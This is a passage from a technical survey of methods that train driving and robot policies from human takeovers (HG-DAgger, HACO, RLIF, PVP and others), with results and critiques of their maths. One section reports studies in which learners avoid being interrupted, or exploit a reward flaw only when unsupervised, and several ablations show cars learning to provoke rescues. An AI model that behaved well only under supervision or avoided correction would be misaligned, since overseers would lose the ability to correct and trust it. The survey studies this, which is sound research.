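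HG-DAgger still relies on a person who notices danger quickly. Kelly and colleagues advise against it where people can't do that.

### Intervention Weighted Regression: takeovers count for more

Discarding the learner's own steps has a cost. After retraining on the takeovers alone, the policy may behave quite differently in places where it used to do well, and so make new mistakes. Mandlekar and colleagues keep both kinds of data and give the takeovers more weight. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, draws equal numbers of human steps (s_I, a_I) and robot steps (s_R, a_R) in training and minimises

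‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖².

If the data contain 9,000 robot steps and 1,000 human ones, each human step counts nine times as much as a robot step. The second term keeps the new policy close to the old one.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm. In one task the arm threaded a rod through a ring, and in the other it put a pod into a coffee machine and closed the lid. People supervised over the internet and took over by holding a button and moving a smartphone. Each operator started with 30 full demonstrations and then added three rounds of takeovers, which together contained about as many human steps as the demonstrations. For comparison, the operators also recorded further full demonstrations with the same number of extra steps.

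| Success rate (task completed) | Threading, 1 operator | Coffee machine, 3 operators |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, no extra weight | 74.7% | – |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

On the threading task, keeping the robot's steps was better than discarding them only with the extra weighting. Mandlekar and colleagues then applied their training rule to the data collected with HG-DAgger, and success was again 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee. So the gain came from the rule, not from better takeovers.

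It might be smaller in a car. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that takeovers cluster around "bottlenecks", such as the moment when the rod enters the ring, where only a precise sequence of movements works. They contrast this with keeping a car on a road, which many different steering commands can do.

The second term also has the unwanted effect of training the policy to repeat whatever the robot did outside takeovers, including its last few actions before the person stepped in.

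### Expert Intervention Learning: silence counts too

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats the car's last few actions before a takeover as errors. It treats the rest of the driving as good enough if the person was watching and did not intervene, so the car need not change those actions even if the person would have driven differently.

The method, Expert Intervention Learning, learns a score Q(s, a) for each action and executes the action with the lowest score. This Q is a cost, so lower is better, unlike the Q of reinforcement learning. The takeovers put three constraints on it, with a threshold B that can simply be 0:

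| Steps | Constraint | Loss when Q violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Car drives, no takeover soon after | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Car drives, just before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Human drives | Q(s, a_h) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a′)) |

Training minimises the sum of the three losses, with an adjustable weight on the last. Without the first two rows, the method reduces to HG-DAgger.

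The earlier example of the car drifting towards a parked van shows how the three methods differ. For Expert Intervention Learning, suppose that "just before" means one step.

| Step | Executed action | HG-DAgger | Intervention Weighted Regression | Expert Intervention Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Road clear | 0.00 (car) | Discard | Copy | Good enough |
| 2. Drift begins | +0.10 (car) | Discard | Copy | Bad |
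| 3. Takeover | −0.40 (human) | Copy | Copy, weight 1.5 | Best available action |
| 4. Past the van | −0.20 (human) | Copy | Copy, weight 1.5 | Best available action |
| 5. Person lets go | 0.00 (car) | Discard | Copy | Good enough |

Only the last column treats the drift at step 2 as a mistake.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, gives a small example of why this matters. At a fork, the right-hand road is fine and the left-hand road always forces the person to take over. A policy could go left every time and then copy the person's recovery perfectly. Its imitation loss on the takeover data would be zero, the same as for a policy that goes right, so HG-DAgger's loss would not favour the better policy. The example leaves out the ordinary demonstrations that Kelly and colleagues start with, which would show the driver turning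 right, so it applies where those demonstrations are sparse.

Spencer and colleagues tested the methods on a real one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. The table shows how many steps it took before the car could reliably make a sharp right turn without a collision, and how jerky its steering was after 24 rounds of training.

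| Method | Human steps | Total steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | Over 1,680 (never succeeded) | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Spencer and colleagues see a clear benefit from using the person's inaction. In simulation, their method needed the fewest steps. On the real car, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions in half as many total steps as their method, but their method drove more smoothly. That makes sense, since a policy trained mostly on emergency recoveries will swerve a lot.

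The method also depends on how the person supervises. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the expert stepped in. An overeager expert used up human steps and kept the learner from making instructive mistakes, while an overly passive one taught it little. In a racing game with an inconsistent expert, both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

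Real people's corrections are inconsistent. *Q-OIL* (2026) used a reference value function to compare the corrections of eight people supervising simulated robot arms with what the robot was about to do. The human's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. Driving a car is more familiar than guiding a robot arm, so drivers may do better, but all three methods here treat every human action as correct. *MILE* (2025) relaxes a different assumption, replacing the fixed rule for when people intervene with a fitted model of when and how they do. In a study with a real robot, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds.

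### HiL-OBC: takeover data for larger driving models

The same loop now serves to correct much larger policies. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, present a framework called HiL-OBC, for human-in-the-loop online behaviour cloning. They leave an existing driving policy in place, such as LMDrive, which is built on a language model, and train a smaller network beside it on human takeovers. From three camera images and the car's motion, the small network predicts the human's controls and the probability P that a takeover is due. The car then executes

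P · (predicted human action) + (1 − P) · (existing policy's action).

This is the blending formula from shared control, with the second input coming from a model trained to imitate the human, so it has the same problem as in the example of the crate in the road.

The training loss has three parts:

L = 1.0 · L_action + 0.8 · L_brake + 1.2 · L_takeover.

The first term is the squared error against the human's controls. The others penalise wrong predictions of whether the human braked and whether a takeover was due. Shi and colleagues say that human drivers watched and took over by keyboard when the car made an error, but also that a formula based on obstacle distance, path error and the gap between the actual and desired state triggered takeovers. It is therefore unclear how far P reflects human judgement.

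The researchers collected the data in eight CARLA towns in varied weather and lighting. Most takeovers happened at junctions and turns, so they added flipped and rotated copies of the takeover images, which brought the dataset to 200,000 frames. About one frame in five included human intervention.

The main measure is a driving score, which combines the percentage of the route completed with an infraction score, where 1 means no violations. On the long routes, the averages over three test runs were:

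| Existing policy | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructNav | 20.5 → 30.1 | 31.7% → 49.9% | 0.698 → 0.625 |
| LFG | 24.2 → 31.9 | 38.9% → 46.9% | 0.673 → 0.642 |
| LMDrive | 27.0 → 35.6 | 46.9% → 54.8% | 0.724 → 0.650 |

Shi and colleagues report that these gains of 32% to 47% in driving score came with fewer traffic violations. The infraction score improved on the two sets of shorter routes but got worse for all three policies on the long routes. A car that gets further has more chances to break rules, so the long-route figures may not mean worse driving per kilometre, but they don't support the claim of fewer violations either.

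With at most 1,500 frames of human intervention data, LMDrive's driving score on the long routes was 26.5, slightly below the 27.0 it had without any. The score rose to 30.7 with 3,000 frames and 33.9 with 4,500. Takeovers by inexperienced drivers were nearly as useful as those by experienced ones (34.5 against 35.6), probably because the errors were obvious. When Shi and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset instead of repeating the loop, the score fell to 12.7. They attribute this to both compounding errors and insufficient data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the loop.

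### What happens to the rejected action

At step 3 of the van example, the car proposed +0.15 and the person steered −0.40. HG-DAgger stores only the −0.40. Training the policy towards −0.40 still moves it away from +0.15, but the squared error is the same for +0.15, which the person rejected, as for −0.95, which is equally far from −0.40 and which the person never saw. Intervention Weighted Regression has the same limitation. Shi and colleagues record the existing policy's action beside the human's at every takeover, but their loss doesn't penalise the policy's action.

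In their copilot paper, Li and colleagues complain more broadly that HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression and Expert Intervention Learning neither use data from the car's own driving nor impose constraints to reduce takeovers. Both criticisms are fair to HG-DAgger. The first is wrong about Intervention Weighted Regression, which trains on the robot's steps, and both are wrong about Expert Intervention Learning, which was designed to keep the car in situations where nobody needs to take over. Cai and colleagues leave Expert Intervention Learning off their similar list.

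Expert Intervention Learning marks what the car did just before a takeover as bad, whatever the person does next. In theory, it can learn from an emergency stop button alone, with no human driving.

The method provides less information about the action the car was proposing at the moment of the takeover. The human's action must score better than every other action on the list, so the rejected action isn't singled out. The comparison also needs a finite list, such as the 64 manoeuvres, whereas a steering wheel turns continuously. Finally, the method assigns blame only within a window before the takeover, whose length the designer chooses. Spencer and colleagues' Q doesn't obey the recursive equation that links one step's value to the next, so if the real mistake came 20 steps before the takeover and the window is 15, the method counts that mistake as good enough.

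## Copilot optimisation: learning to need fewer takeovers

Copilot optimisation aims to train a car to drive well without a human ready to take over. It penalises the takeover itself, and a value function propagates the penalty back to the actions that led to it, so designers don't have to choose in advance how many earlier actions to penalise.

### Two meanings of "copilot"

In copilot optimisation, the copilot is a person who protects a car while it learns, whereas Reddy and colleagues use the word for software that helps a human pilot. Readers can tell which meaning an author intends by checking whether the human remains after training. Reddy and colleagues' software still needs its pilot, but Li and colleagues tested their trained car without the human copilot.

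The literature doesn't distinguish between the two. Li and colleagues treat "human-AI copilot or shared autonomy" as one family of methods, in which person and machine act simultaneously, and cite Reddy's work as part of it, but in their own method the person and the car take turns.

### EGPO: a trained policy as the guardian

The human-as-guardian idea began without a human in the main experiments. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, compare training to a driving lesson, in which the student drives and the instructor sits ready to take over. Their instructor was a driving policy that they had trained in advance. In their method, EGPO, software compares the learner's proposed action a_n with what this guardian policy E would do:

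- if E(a_n | s) ≥ η, the car executes a_n;
- otherwise, the guardian takes over and the car executes an action from E.

The threshold η sets how strict the guardian is. At 0 the guardian never steps in, and at a very high value it leaves the learner no freedom to practise. Results got worse as η rose above 0.05. Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler gate, which stepped in whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the road's edge. With this gate, success on test drives fell from 85% to 57%, probably because a few distance rules can't cover every danger.

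EGPO still uses a written reward, which creates a loophole. A learner that drives dangerously all the time gets a skilled guardian to drive for it, and collects the reward for the guardian's driving. Peng and colleagues close the loophole with a limit C on takeover steps, which they set at 20 per drive. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

reward − λ · (takeover steps − C),

with later steps discounted as usual. The number λ works as a price per takeover step. A feedback controller, similar to the one in cruise control, raises the price when the learner exceeds its limit and lowers it again afterwards. With a cruder update rule for λ, training became unstable and success fell to 67%.

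EGPO trained for about 200,000 steps on 100 MetaDrive maps and was tested on 50 others. It reached the destination on 85% of test drives, compared with 86% for the guardian, and averaged 0.56 safety violations per drive, compared with the guardian's 1.26. The best ordinary reinforcement learner in the comparison reached the destination on 68% of drives.

One objection is that anyone who can supply such a guardian already has a car that can drive itself. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) makes a similar point, noting that EGPO assumes a good expert policy for the task the learner is meant to master. Weaker guardians, which succeeded only 60% or 30% of the time, also led to more safety violations by the learner in training and less reward in tests.

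Peng and colleagues present the trained guardian as a stand-in for a person, and they also ran one small trial with a staff member as the guardian. The car reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, while a reinforcement learner with a safety constraint needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%. There were about 6 violations in total during training with the person, compared with several hundred for the reinforcement learners. The trial used only one map, so it can't show whether the car could handle new roads.

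In another EGPO experiment, Peng and colleagues set the reward to zero, so that takeovers were the only guidance. Success fell from 85% to 79%, so the written reward seemed to contribute surprisingly little.

### HACO's objective, term by term

A year later much the same team published Human-AI Copilot Optimization, or HACO, the method in Li and colleagues' 2022 paper. A person replaces both the guardian policy and the software gate, and the written reward disappears. The car's policy maximises the average of

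Q(s, a) + α · H(π) − Q_int(s, a).

Q is the proxy value, a learned score for actions. H is the entropy, or spread, of the policy's actions, and α is its weight. Q_int is the expected future takeover cost.

**The proxy value.** Without a reward, the scores have to come from the person. At every takeover step, training minimises

Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h),

which lowers the score of the car's action and raises the score of the human's. In the example of the parked van, it lowers the score of +0.15 specifically, because that is the action the person rejected. HG-DAgger's loss can't single it out.

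These scores exist only where someone took over, so HACO spreads them to the rest of the drive with the usual recursive equation, minus the reward:

Q(s, a) ≈ γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) − α · log π(a′ | s′) ].

Here a is the action the vehicle executed, and a′ is the action the car's own policy would take next. If the entropy term is small and γ is 0.99, as in the experiments, a value of 10 at one step becomes 9.9 one step earlier and about 8.2 twenty steps earlier.

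At a takeover step, the recursive equation constrains the score of the human's action, because the vehicle executed it, but no term directly stops the score of the rejected action from continuing to fall.

The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(a | s). A policy that sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right has a higher entropy than one that always goes left. Li and colleagues include this term because a car that tries too few actions rarely reaches the situations that the person's actions have marked as good, so the value of those situations can't spread to earlier steps.

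**The intervention value.** This term follows its own recursive equation:

Q_int(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ · E[ Q_int(s′, a′) ],

where C is the intervention cost of the current step. It may seem redundant, since the proxy value already marks down rejected actions. Li and colleagues argue that it's necessary because Q describes the car and the person together. When the car heads for the edge of the road, the person rescues it and drives well for a while. The proxy value can credit the car with that good stretch of driving, although the car won't have a rescuer later.

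### What a takeover costs

The simplest intervention cost would be 1 whenever the person takes over. But people react late, so a flat penalty could punish a car that is already correcting itself. HACO instead compares the directions of the two actions, treating each (steering, throttle) pair as an arrow:

C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cost is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

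Suppose the car proposes (0.4, 0.5), which means steering right with some throttle, and the person chooses (−0.4, 0.5), which means steering left with the same throttle. The product a_n · a_h is 0.4 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09. Each arrow has length √0.41, so the cosine is 0.09 / 0.41 ≈ 0.22 and the cost is about 0.78. The table adds other invented cases, in which negative throttle means braking.

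| Situation | Car | Human | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car steers right, human left | (0.4, 0.5) | (−0.4, 0.5) | 0.78 |
| Car already correcting itself | (−0.35, 0.2) | (−0.4, 0.1) | 0.04 |
| Car accelerates, human brakes | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | 2 |
| Car brakes gently, human brakes fully | (0, −0.1) | (0, −1) | 0 |
| Opposite steering, no throttle | (0.2, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | 2 |
| Opposite steering, full throttle | (0.2, 1) | (−0.2, 1) | 0.08 |

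The cosine works as intended in the second row, where a late takeover has almost no cost. But it ignores the size of an action, so in the fourth row the cost is zero even though the car barely brakes and the person has to brake hard. The last two rows may show a worse problem. The car and the person disagree about steering by the same amount in both, but the cost is 26 times lower at full throttle, where the mistake is probably more dangerous.

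The proxy value partly makes up for this. It is learned by comparing the two actions themselves, so it still becomes higher for full braking than for gentle braking. But the two actions count as agreement in the term meant to reduce takeovers.

HACO also applies the cost only at the first step of a takeover. Li and colleagues reason that the person objected to what the car was proposing at that moment, and that the car's later proposals, made while the person is driving, didn't cause the takeover. For the parked van, that means a cost at step 3 and none at step 4. If the first step costs 0.78, an action twenty steps earlier that led directly to the takeover has an expected cost of about 0.64. However, the cost doesn't depend on how long the takeover lasts, so a car that needs help for two seconds gets the same cost as one that needs it for a minute if their first proposals were equally wrong.

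### Results in MetaDrive and CARLA

Li and colleagues trained the car on 50 MetaDrive maps and tested it without human help on 50 others. During training, the person kept their hands on a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take over. The table compares HACO with a standard reinforcement learner, SAC, and with two of the methods that copy human corrections.

| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Violations per test drive | Test success |
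|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,770 | 0.73 | 82% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 50,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 64% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 4% |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.16 | 98% |

HACO trained in 50 minutes, while SAC needed over 30 times as many steps and had over 90 times as many violations during training. The trained cars are about equally good. HACO's car still failed on one drive in six and had about five times as many violations per drive as the human.

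The comparison with the copying methods is less clear-cut. Both methods started from 30,000 recorded human steps, because the researchers found that 10,000 or 20,000 weren't enough to teach basic driving. But plain copying of a slightly larger recording succeeded on only 1% of drives, so HG-DAgger was correcting a policy that could hardly drive. In the EGPO experiments, plain copying reached 57% with 250,000 steps recorded from the trained guardian. HG-DAgger may therefore have reached only 4% because copying needs more data in MetaDrive, rather than because it uses takeovers badly. Li and colleagues also ran each of the two methods only once.

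HACO's learned values partly reflected the supervisor's driving style. In one scene the car could pass another vehicle on either side, but the learned values were much higher on the right. Li and colleagues say this resembles the human's preference.

In CARLA, the car received a simplified view from above instead of distance readings. It trained in Town 1 and was tested without human help in Town 2. After 8,000 steps, or about ten minutes, HACO succeeded on 35% of drives. PPO, another reinforcement learner, needed 500,000 steps to reach the same success rate, and had 80.8 safety violations in tests compared with HACO's 11.8. This is good evidence that HACO learns quickly from images, but not that it learns to drive well, since it still failed on about two-thirds of drives.

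The work has other limits:

- One person took part in each experiment. The researchers repeated the main HACO experiment three times and ran most of the ablations, in which they removed or changed one part of the method, only once.
- The supervisor's habits matter a lot. When the person took over less often but for longer stretches, success dropped to 40%.
- The car drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions. Li and colleagues blame the rescues, in which people usually slow down. The cosine may contribute, because it adds no cost when the car accelerates gently and the person accelerates hard, but nobody has tested this.
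- Supervision is tiring. Sessions lasted nearly an hour, and participants rested for at least three hours afterwards.

The research group decisionforce provides downloadable code on its software page, *HACO*. An easier version with one map and keyboard control takes about ten minutes, while the full task with 50 maps takes an hour.

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical limit on the danger during training. Let ε be the highest chance that the person's own action is unsafe and κ measure how many unsafe actions the person lets through. K′ is the size of the range of actions the person tolerates. Their bound on the expected discounted number of failures is

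(1 / (1 − γ)) · [ ε + κ + γ ε² K′ / (1 − γ) ].

The ε² looks like a mistake, because the preceding lines of the proof lead to ε, as in the matching term of Peng and colleagues' earlier bound. With γ = 0.99, K′ = 1, and ε and κ both at 0.001, the printed bound is about 0.2 failures and the corrected one is about 10. Both proofs also assume that no action's probability density exceeds 1, which is false for a policy that concentrates on a narrow range of steering angles. The low violation counts are therefore better evidence of safety than the theorem.

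### The car that wanted rescuing and the car that never moved

Two of HACO's ablations ended with a success rate of zero.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues removed the intervention value, and the car learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. During training this made the person take over, and the person's good driving raised the proxy values. In the tests nobody took over, and the car drove off the road.

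HACO's version of this experiment ran only once, but EGPO had failed in the same way. Without its limit on takeovers, the EGPO learner also headed for the edge, and its success rate was zero in all five runs. A learner that benefits from rescues without being penalised for them can learn to depend on them, and this is one of the better-supported findings in this line of work.

In the other ablation, the researchers kept the intervention value but replaced the cosine with a flat cost of 1. In tests, the car stayed at its starting point. Li and colleagues think mistimed takeovers penalised too many correct actions, so the car couldn't learn to drive properly. This explanation is plausible, but a single run can't establish it.

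### What theory predicts about overridden learners

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) described a similar problem before either method existed. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for fetching boxes therefore falls to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in and shuts it down only to keep it dry.

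Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it does so depends on a small detail of its arithmetic. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both update an action's value towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′).

Q-learning uses the best available action for a′, even if a supervisor would never allow it, whereas Sarsa uses the action the machine executes next, including any override.

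Suppose a car can take a narrow shortcut worth 10 or a main road worth 6, but a nervous safety driver usually stops it in the shortcut, reducing the shortcut's value to 4. With Q-learning, the car still learns a value of 10 for the shortcut, as long as the driver sometimes lets it through. With Sarsa, it learns a value close to 4 and takes the main road.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to more algorithms. It splits Sarsa into an "empirical" version, which uses the executed action as above, and a "virtual" version, which uses the action the policy would have chosen. It also includes evolution strategies, which try many policies and keep those with the highest total reward.

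| Algorithm | What it uses to judge the future | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best available action | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | Its own policy's next action | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | Next executed action | Avoids places where overrides reduce reward |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward of the whole policy | Any behaviour that pays under supervision |

They tested this with a task that an agent could do in simulation or for real. In the real task, the agent earned a reward of 2 for honest work and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In simulation, it earned 0 and 1. Before any real attempt, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real attempt and the agent was penalised 3.

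Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor stopped them each time. Empirical Sarsa learned to exploit it only in simulation. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which avoided exploiting the flaw in simulation but exploited it in reality. Each algorithm produced the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer the learners that the supervisor kept stopping, because their behaviour made the flaw in the reward obvious.

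This theory only partly predicts what happened to HACO. HACO's proxy value combines the executed action with the next action of the car's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does, so in theory it should ignore takeovers and never learn to rely on them. EGPO's update has the same form. Yet without a penalty for takeovers, both cars drove towards the edge.

The likely reason is that the theorem requires the learner to execute every action in every situation repeatedly, and a good guardian prevents this by never letting the car drive off the road. The learner therefore never observes what happens after the car leaves the road. Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by making interruptions random, so that the learner sometimes gets to carry on. In one of their examples, a robot is at the edge of a cliff, and letting it carry on could send it over the edge.

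The theorem also assumes a table with a separate entry for every action, whereas both cars used neural networks, which have to estimate the value of untried actions. HACO also violates the theorem's assumption of a fixed reward, because it learns its values from the takeovers. But the lack of a fixed reward can't be the whole explanation, since EGPO had a reward and failed too.

The theory fits the intervention value better. Langlois and Everitt point out that it matters which action the computer logs. If it logs the car's proposed steering of +0.15, followed by the safe drive past the van, the car will learn that steering at vans is safe. The takeover is then part of the environment's response to the car's proposal, so even Q-learning takes it into account. HACO deliberately uses the car's proposals in this way for its intervention cost, so that the car learns which ones lead to takeovers.

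As a side effect, any behaviour that avoids takeovers meets the objective, whether the car drives well, makes mistakes that the supervisor doesn't notice, or stands still without anyone objecting. The car that never moved looks a lot like the warehouse robot that stays indoors, although Li and colleagues' explanation of mistimed penalties may be enough to account for it.

The two lines of work also treat interruptions in opposite ways. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is right and that an interruption carries no information about the task, so a good learner should ignore it. HACO has no reward and learns what good driving is almost entirely from interruptions. A real safety driver makes both kinds of interruption. They may take over because the car was about to hit a van, or because another road user wanted to get past, as happened on Kendall and colleagues' test road. Neither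 approach gives the learner a way to distinguish them.

### HAIM-DRL: a cost for disturbing other traffic

A car can avoid takeovers and still be a nuisance to the drivers behind it. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, keep HACO's three terms and subtract a fourth, the expected cost of disturbing traffic:

Q(s, a) + α · H(π) − Q_int(s, a) − Q_dist(s, a).

They extend the driving-school comparison to explain it. A student learns from the instructor's demonstrations and takeovers, but also from the horn of the driver behind after braking too suddenly. Huang and colleagues call this feedback "implicit intervention". No person actually intervenes, however. The software uses a standard formula for how drivers follow one another to predict the average speed of the vehicles behind. If v_now is their present average and v_later the predicted one, the cost is

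C_dist = 1 − exp(−(v_later − v_now)).

The software applies this cost only when the car's acceleration crosses a set threshold, so that ordinary small adjustments don't count.

Huang and colleagues want to discourage sudden braking, but their formula, as printed, rewards the car for slowing the traffic behind it. If the vehicles behind slow from 12 to 10 metres per second, the penalty is negative, at 1 − e² ≈ −6.4. If they speed up by the same amount, the penalty is 0.86. The exponent's sign may be a misprint that isn't in the software. With that sign reversed, slowing the traffic by 2 metres per second would give a penalty of 0.86, as intended.

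The MetaDrive experiments used one supervisor with seven years of driving experience, and the researchers repeated the main ones three times.

| | HACO | HAIM-DRL |
|---|---|---|
| Test success | 83% | 85% |
| Violations in training | 30.05 | 29.84 |
| Violations per test drive | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Disturbance rate | 0.038 | 0.0023 |

The differences in success and safety are well within the variation between runs. The disturbance rate is about 16 times lower, which is a real change in behaviour, but it appears to count how often the car's acceleration crosses the threshold. The same event triggers the penalty in training, so the lower rate shows that the car learned to avoid the penalty. It doesn't show how much time the drivers behind would save. The simulated vehicles behind also follow the formula that the software uses to predict them, which real drivers won't.

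Huang and colleagues call their method reward-free, and they argue for learning from takeovers partly because a good driving reward is hard to write. Yet the disturbance cost is itself a hand-written formula, with a threshold and a weight that someone had to choose. It covers something the supervisor can't easily judge from the driver's seat, but it brings back some of the design problem that HACO had removed.

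## Takeovers as rewards and value labels

Huang and colleagues added a hand-written cost function to HACO. Other researchers have studied how well a car can learn to drive when its only feedback is that a person took over. They either turn the takeover into a reward, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use, or write scores directly into the value function.

### Driving until the safety driver steps in

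Kendall and colleagues rewarded their car for forward speed until a takeover ended the drive, and no step had a negative reward. The takeover mattered because it cut off all later rewards:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · (1 − d) · Q(s′, π(s′)),

where d is 1 if the drive has just ended and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.9 and a constant speed, the last action before a takeover keeps 10% of the value it would otherwise have. An action twenty steps earlier keeps 89%. The blame fades quickly, and the choice of γ determines how quickly.

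The test road was 250 metres long. One version of the car learned from raw camera images. Another first compressed each image into a short list of numbers, using a second network that trained alongside the policy.

| Policy | Distance driven in training | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
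| Learned from compressed images | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

The best version drove the whole road after 11 training drives, which together covered less than the length of the road. These are the best results for each version, all from one private road at no more than 10 km/h. They show that the method can work on a real car, but not how reliably. In simulation, stricter rules for ending a drive produced better policies, which suggests that a safety driver should step in early.

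Kendall and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this reward. A car trained only to avoid takeovers may not attempt difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic. The signal also weakens as the car improves, because takeovers become rare.

### RLIF: a penalty just before the takeover

*RLIF* (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removed the speed reward as well. It assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. An ordinary reinforcement learner then trains on all the data, including the steps the human drove.

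RLIF is based on the argument that people can notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. Suppose a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision. A method that copies takeovers learns to brake hard at the last moment, while RLIF learns to avoid the actions that made braking necessary. RLIF therefore doesn't require the human to drive well.

The timing of the takeover does have to be informative. Luo and colleagues model it like this:

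- if Q_ref(s, a_h) > Q_ref(s, a_n) + δ, the human takes over with probability β;
- otherwise, the human takes over with probability 1 − β.

Q_ref is the human's private judgement of how good each action is, and δ is how much worse the machine's action can be before the human objects. At β = 0.95, the value used in the experiments, the average penalty is 0.95 for a bad action and 0.05 for a tolerable one. Random lapses by the human therefore slow learning but don't change which action appears better. At β = 0.5 the two penalties are equal, so takeovers give no information about which action is better. Below 0.5, the learner would learn to choose the bad actions.

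This model allows for random mistakes but not for consistent ones. If a nervous supervisor takes over at every roundabout no matter how well the car is driving, RLIF will teach the car to avoid roundabouts. A parked car also gets the highest possible total reward, 0, unless the supervisor takes over to get it moving.

Luo and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails by having simulated humans of varying skill supervise simulated robots. A score of 100 equals the performance of a reference expert.

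| Task | Human's own score | RLIF, informative takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

With informative takeovers, the walker learned to walk very well from a human who could hardly make it walk. With random takeovers, it ended up about as good as the human. This makes sense because only the learner's own steps can be penalised, so the human's steps look better even when the timing of the takeovers means nothing, and the learner drifts towards copying them.

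Another experiment varied the quality of the judgement. With the poorly skilled human, the walker scored 103 when the judgement came from an expert-level policy, 67 when it came from a mediocre one and 34 when it came from a very poor one.

The theory separates judging from driving too. Let G_driver be how far the human's own driving falls short of the best possible, and G_judge the same shortfall for the policy that the human has in mind when judging. Luo and colleagues' limits on the learner's shortfall are

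- DAgger: G_driver + δε / (1 − γ),
- RLIF: min(G_driver, G_judge) + δε / (1 − γ),

where ε measures how often the learner's actions differ from the human's or the judge's. If G_driver is 10, G_judge is 2 and the last term is 5, the limits are 15 and 7. They conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. A lower limit doesn't prove that in any particular case, although they do give an example in which the limits are exact. The proof also assumes that the human would accept a machine that acted just as they do, which restricts how much better the judge can be than the driver.

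Luo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm with a human supervisor. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and succeeded in all 20 test attempts after about 20 minutes of training. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts. They mention the safety driver only as an illustration and ran no driving experiments.

### Proxy Value Propagation: +1 for the human, −1 for the car

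RLIF penalises what the car did just before the takeover, but does not use the action the car was proposing at the takeover. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses that proposed action in a method called PVP. The team, largely from the group behind EGPO and HACO, first presented PVP in 2023.

Giving the human's action a reward of +1 and the car's rejected action a reward of −1 doesn't work, because reinforcement learning judges an action partly by the state that follows it, and the rejected action was never carried out. Only the +1 rewards are usable. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the car learned to drive badly so that the human would take over and earn it more reward, much as cars trained with EGPO and HACO did when takeovers carried no penalty.

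PVP therefore sets the values directly. At every takeover step, training minimises

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

Multiplying this out gives

Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2 + 2 · (Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)).

The last term is twice HACO's loss. On its own, it keeps falling as the two scores move further apart, so the scores can grow without limit. Adding the squares prevents this and puts the minimum at +1 and −1.

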